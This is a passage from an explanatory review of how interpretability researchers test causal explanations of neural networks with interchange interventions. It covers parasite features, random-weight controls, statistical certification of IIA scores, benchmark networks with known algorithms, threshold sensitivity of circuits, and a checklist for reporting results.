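Removing the plane caused about three more errors per thousand problems, slightly more than removing a random plane but far fewer than losing the carry should cause. So changing the state within the plane is enough to control the answer, even though Llama hardly needs the plane to add. The gender rule has no equivalent test because the model never follows that rule.

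Sutter and colleagues caution that earlier work has found that later parts of a language model sometimes compensate when researchers remove one part. A second copy of the carry may also exist elsewhere in the model. A small loss of accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the plane is unused, but not proof.

The ablation is evidence against a carry in this plane, but it doesn't rule one out earlier in the network. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama forms the sum in layer 18, and the plane is in layer 20. Even if the model had used a carry to compute the sum, it would probably no longer need the carry two layers later. Llama also doesn't compensate for every loss, since its accuracy fell sharply when Feucht and colleagues turned off their 28 neurons in layer 18.

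### Other ways to carry, or not to

Finding a parasite feature doesn't show that the network lacks the hypothesised variable. Sutter and colleagues point out that Llama might still represent the carry non-linearly. Studies of arithmetic in language models suggest several possibilities.

Separate parts of the network may handle the carry and the digits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that each affect one digit of the answer. In one test the base was 347 + 231 = 578 and the source was 347 + 415 = 762, whose units digits carry a 1. They replaced the activations of the units-digit neurons in the base with those from the source. If this also transferred the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. They conclude that other mechanisms probably determine the carry.

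Alternatively, the carry may not be a yes-no variable. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They argue that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the total of the digits to the right, scaled so that 1 is enough to carry, and then rounds it down. For the tens digit of 27 + 64, this quantity is (7 + 4)/10 = 1.1, which rounds down to a carry of 1. When the quantity is close to the threshold, such as 0.9 or 1.1, a little noise can push the estimate across it, which would explain why the model's answers are often off by one. Their evidence comes mainly from probes and the arrangement of states in the last layer, so it shows less about what the model uses than a swap would.

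Llama may also add without carrying, in which case there would be no carry variable to find. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with its own period. For example, on a circle with 100 positions, moving 64 steps forward from 27 leads to 91 without a separate step for the tens digit.

### When are two directions unrelated?

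By definition, a parasite feature's two directions must be "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define. They offer two conditions, either of which they think should generally be enough. The first is that the two features are conceptually distinct and causally unrelated in the data, so a competent model should process them separately. The second is that moving the network's state along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

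The first condition fits gender and verb number well. It fits less well in another of their experiments, in which Llama judged sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The map used the topic, entertainment or food, to control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. At layer 22 it made the predicted label about 37 times as probable relative to the other, even for nouns and adjectives absent from the training data. The adjectives should determine the sentiment, but the condition describes what a competent model should do, and Llama may not do that. If people write more favourably about concerts than about breakfasts, a model might have learned to use the topic as a weak clue.

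The swaps in that experiment also moved the log-odds by about 1.5 on average when base and source had the same topic, where they should have had no effect. A shift of that size changes the odds by a factor of more than four. The map had learned partly to link topic with sentiment and partly to push the output towards the expected label.

The carry fails the first condition because a carry raises the answer by 10 in ordinary addition, so the two features are related by definition. The argument that this plane is parasitic must therefore depend on the second condition, and so on the landscape plot and the ablation. Sutter and colleagues also say that neither condition is necessary. Two directions might interact while another part of the network cancels the interaction on ordinary inputs, so finding an interaction wouldn't prove that the model uses the feature.

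## Which checks expose which failure

Different failures need different checks. Asking for a change of 1 or 7 instead of 10 showed that the carry in Llama was spurious. A similar test wouldn't reveal the failure in the network that stores squares, because that network does use the site and only the description of its contents is wrong. In the table, "yes" means that a check would reveal the failure, and "partly" means that it would do so only in some cases or would only raise a doubt. Some entries come from experiments and others follow from the worked examples.

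| Failure | Random weights | Wrong variable | Held-out combinations | Simpler map | Ablation | Naturalness of the swapped state | Sign or midpoint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Squaring | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Encoder-decoder map | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Dormant direction | Partly | Untested | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
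| Parasite feature | Probably not | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The lookup table and the squaring network wrongly pass the **random-weights control**, because both learned their task and so their scores fall when the weights are random. The carry would probably pass too, since a random network is unlikely to have a direction that adds 10 to its answers. For a dormant direction, the result depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Makelov and colleagues randomised one MLP inside a trained GPT-2, and DAS still found a direction with a strong effect.

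**Wrong variable.** In the lookup table, searching for the first digit alone can show that the site still holds both digits, but it can't show that the network has memorised its answers. In the squaring network, the difference and its square both score 100%, so IIA can't distinguish between them.

**Held-out combinations.** To expose a lookup table, the researcher has to withhold combinations from the network's training as well as from the search for a map. Testing on new names exposed the encoder-decoder map on a random Pythia model, but testing on new objects didn't expose the maps that had learned to compare objects in general. Dormant directions and parasite features can work on any input, so new inputs may not reveal them.

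**Simpler map.** This check doesn't help with the lookup table or the squaring network, because neither needs a learned map. In the three-unit network with a dormant unit, swapping single units instead of rotated directions picks out the right unit, but it would miss any variable spread over several neurons. Plain rotations failed to find the carry in Llama but found the made-up gender rule in GPT-2 medium.

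**Ablation.** Removing a single direction can wrongly suggest that it carried the input. In the three-unit network, an input of 5 gives the state (5, 0, 5) and the output 5. Removing the diagonal of the first two units leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0 because the ablation pushes the dormant unit to −2.5. Setting both units to 0 leaves the output at 5. It is therefore safer to remove the whole plane that contains both directions, as Sutter and colleagues did for the carry. Ablation doesn't help with the first three failures, because the network needs those sites whatever we call their contents.

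**Naturalness.** Encoder-decoder maps and parasite features may pass this check because both can produce states that real inputs also produce. The check also raises false alarms, since swapping the correct unit in the three-unit network produces an unnatural state.

**Sign or midpoint.** Suppose we write a half-and-half mixture of the codes for (1, 1) and (5, 5) into the lookup table's site, with z = 5. If the table's units respond in proportion to their input, the outputs for 7 and 15 tie, and 11 gets no support. This shows that the site has no continuous scale, but it doesn't rule out addition, because a network that adds could also give each sum its own unit. A sign test requires an extra output, and it can also catch an encoder-decoder map that changes one input bit to set another variable. For the carry, Sutter and colleagues did something similar to a midpoint test in their landscape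 plots, where they wrote in values across a whole plane.

### Random networks under two kinds of map

The random-weights control gives very different results for different classes of map.

| Network with random weights | Map | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks, nested equality | Rotation | At most 64% |
| Small networks, nested equality | RevNet | Over 80% |
| BERT, entailment | Rotation | 36% to 39% |
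| Pythia, sentences about giving | RevNet | 100% |

None of these networks can do its task, but their internal states still contain most or all of the input. A rotation can only combine whatever useful mixtures of the input the random layers happen to contain, whereas a RevNet can compare the objects itself.

A high score on a trained network is evidence of learning only if the same search scores much lower on a random network. The comparison is fair only if both searches use the same class of map, the same number of coordinates and the same amount of data. This control doesn't detect every failure, however.

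### Sorting inputs by whether swaps succeed

Li and colleagues try to get more information out of the score itself by searching for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs pass the two-way swap test. They start a group from each of the ten inputs that pass with the most others, then add inputs one by one. The largest group becomes a "bucket", and they can then repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

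In the logic task, "(A and B) or C", interventions had succeeded or failed depending on whether A and B were both true, so Li and colleagues made "A and B" a variable. DAS found this variable almost perfectly at one site and less well at an earlier one. Sorting the inputs at the earlier site separated them by whether A was true. The two passes started from a hypothesis that contained only the final answer and recovered the intermediate steps. Li and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

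They also tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on prompts that list ten people filling containers with liquids and end with a question about who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs among 512 prompts passed. The hypothesis held for questions about the first three people or the last, and mostly failed for the six in between. A rule based on position alone picked out a group of new prompts with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's sparse autoencoder features picked out a group with 98%.

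A third test is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for where Llama 3.1 8B represents the language spoken in a city and got an IIA of only 14.3%. After sorting, they found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. They took this to mean that the site distinguishes a few major languages. But within each group, the base and source have the same language, so the answer shouldn't change, and a swap with no effect would also score nearly 100%.

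Sorting inputs by whether their swaps succeed is most useful for intermediate scores. If every swap succeeds, all the inputs end up in one group, and a lookup table or parasite feature that scores perfectly looks the same as a correct explanation. The researcher also has to supply the task and the first hypothesis.

### Statistical guarantees

Asiaee replaces the bound for a fixed number of pairs with a confidence sequence, which lets researchers stop a test whenever they like. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain the true score.

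The more efficient version works like a series of bets. Let $B_t$ be 1 if swap number $t$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $m$ be a candidate value for the true IIA. A bettor who starts with a capital of 1 has, after $n$ swaps,

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, fixed before the result of swap $t$ is known. If $m$ is the true IIA, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Any $m$ for which it does reach 20 can therefore be ruled out.

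Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The "high-level models" were smaller versions of the network, made by removing or merging units in a layer of 512. Each test swapped every remaining unit with probability p. The best version with 256 units had these results:

| Swap probability | Estimated IIA | Swaps to certify at least 90%: betting | Swaps to certify at least 90%: simpler bound |
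|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 64 | 1,141 |
| 0.5 | 68.9% | Not certified | Not certified |

Betting needs fewer swaps because it exploits the low variance of the results when nearly all swaps succeed. The second row shows how much a guarantee depends on the interventions it covers.

Asiaee's method also lets the researcher concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail and then reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased. This didn't clearly reduce the number of swaps needed. In one comparison, sampling guided by earlier failures took a median of 118 swaps over five runs to show that an IIA was below 70%, while ordinary random sampling took 88.

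None of this addresses the failures in the table. Asiaee states that the method covers estimating a score, not whether the chosen explanation captures the right causal structure. The method would certify the lookup table's score as easily as an adding network's.

### Networks with known algorithms

To find out whether a test picks out the right explanation, researchers need networks whose algorithms they already know. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers of this kind. Of these, 85 implement algorithms taken from simple programs, and the last implements a simplified account of how GPT-2 completes sentences about giving.

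An earlier technique trains a network so that swaps at chosen components have the effects that an algorithm predicts. Gupta and colleagues found that other components can still influence the answer. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2. One component of the network computes 3x + 2, two others compute x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. Swapping the first component always gives the predicted answer, because the other two cancel, so IIA is 100%. But swapping the component that computes x changes the output, even though that component doesn't correspond to any variable in the algorithm.

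Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped a component outside the algorithm. They trained until IIA and a second score, the share of these swaps that left the answer unchanged, both reached 100%. Networks trained without the penalty also reached an IIA of 100%, but their outside components often had large effects. The second score would be useful in any IIA report because it tests the components that the hypothesis says the network doesn't use.

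The benchmark can also rank methods that search for the relevant components. On its 16 main networks, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison had shown no significant difference between the two, but it covered only a few tasks and relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand.

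Some components outside the known algorithms did affect the output when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero instead of swapping them, though many researchers consider that kind of ablation unreliable. The networks are also very small, and the algorithms' variables correspond to whole attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark doesn't yet test searches for directions within a layer, where dormant directions and parasite features arise.

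### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a good explanation should help us predict what a network will do in new situations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this so far in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used variables that DAS can locate in Llama 3 8B to predict whether the model would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly.

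Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable's state from a new prompt into runs on prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. It then measures how often the output matches what the model's answer to the new prompt implies. If the output matches reliably across many contexts, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. It needs no examples of wrong answers.

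The researchers compared it with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise right answers from the state at the last token. The scores below are AUC-ROC values, not accuracies. Each is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task and change in the prompts | Llama's accuracy | Simulation | Confidence (best version) | Probe |
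|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two bounds? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Who receives the object? Another language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Facts about entities such as cities. New examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions. Added distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Following an instruction. Reworded template | 97% → 92% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

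Simulation was best on eight of ten such changes, mainly because its scores dropped less when the prompts changed. On the price task with familiar prompts, the probe had scored 0.96 and simulation 0.91. With the new currency format, the probe fell to 0.63 and simulation to 0.86.

The results depend on some knowledge of the task. In the price and instruction rows, simulation used a rule for extracting the answer from the model's text. When it used the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead, it scored only 0.62 and 0.66. The advantage was also small on exam questions, where the high-level model covers little more than the multiple-choice format.

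Huang and colleagues found that sites with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some sites in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes those variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. They recommend choosing the site that predicts better when two sites have similar IIAs.

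This is good evidence that some variables found with DAS are informative beyond the swaps used to find them. But it covers only whether an answer is right. The variables were also compared with confidence and probes, not with variables known to be spurious, so we don't know how well a parasite feature would do.

### How the threshold changes the circuit

Researchers often call a set of components a circuit if its IIA exceeds a threshold such as 90%. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much the choice of threshold matters. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones read so far was odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate.

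In each test, a network read three bits from the base and, separately, three from the source. The researchers replaced the values of some hidden units in the base run with their values from the source run, and the network then read three more bits. They tested every set of hidden units on all 512 combinations of the nine bits. At a threshold of 90%, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

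The circuit size can change with the IIA threshold even if the network stays the same. For one parity network, with weights between those of two training checkpoints, the best set of up to three units had an IIA of 94.0%. Three units are enough at a threshold of 90%, but a threshold of 95% requires at least four.

The same happens in language models. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set of attention heads for the task about giving had three heads at 90% and four at 95%, with the second figure based on a search among the 14 most influential heads. He and colleagues also followed a model of the same design late in its training:

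| Training step | IIA of the best pair of heads | Circuit size at 90% | Circuit size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 2 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 2 | 3 |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 2 | 3 |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 |

The model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. With a 95% cutoff, a researcher might report that the circuit had grown and then shrunk, even though the best pair's score had changed by less than three points.

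Scores close to the threshold also take many more tests to settle. If the best set has a true IIA of $\mu$ and the threshold is $\tau$, then certifying with an error rate of 5% that the set passes takes at least this many interventions on average:

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

At a threshold of 90%, the test needs about 290 interventions if the true IIA is 94%, 1,260 if it is 92% and 5,200 if it is 91%. Halving the gap between the true IIA and the threshold roughly quadruples the number needed. Small samples are especially risky near the threshold. In six models with GPT-2's architecture, He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. Estimates from 100 prompts supported those claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time.

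### What a report of IIA should state

Many of these problems are easier to spot if the claim is precise. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend stating the quantity being estimated, the interventions allowed, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the three-digit adder, those explanations would include the sum, any one-to-one recoding of it, and a lookup table indexed by the first two digits.

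A report of IIA should therefore give:

- **The search.** The site, the number of coordinates and the class of alignment map, with the results of every layer and random seed tried. Picking the best of many sites inflates the score, so it takes more data. Under the simple bound for a fixed sample, a margin of two points for the best of 32 layers takes about 8,900 pairs per layer, instead of 4,600 for a single site.
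- **The pairs.** How the researcher chose and filtered them, the network's accuracy before filtering, and the share of inputs removed.
- **The baseline.** The do-nothing score, with separate results for pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it should stay the same.
- **The split.** Whether the test pairs contained new inputs, new values or new names, or only new combinations of inputs that the search had already used.
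- **The uncertainty.** An interval around the score, and whether the sample size was fixed in advance. If not, the interval should be one that allows for early stopping.
- **The threshold.** Any cut-off, when the researcher chose it, and what the result would be at nearby values. He and colleagues show that this can be done in advance. They recorded 224 claims about circuits in language models, with their thresholds and expected costs, before the final tests. They tested 223 and certified 220.
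- **The controls.** The score of the same search on random weights and on at least one plausible but wrong variable, and the effect of swapping components that the hypothesis says don't matter.
- **The site's ordinary role.** What happens when the researcher removes the whole subspace the swap acts on, and how far the swapped states are from natural ones.
- **Predictions.** How well the variable predicts the network's behaviour on a kind of input that played no part in the search.
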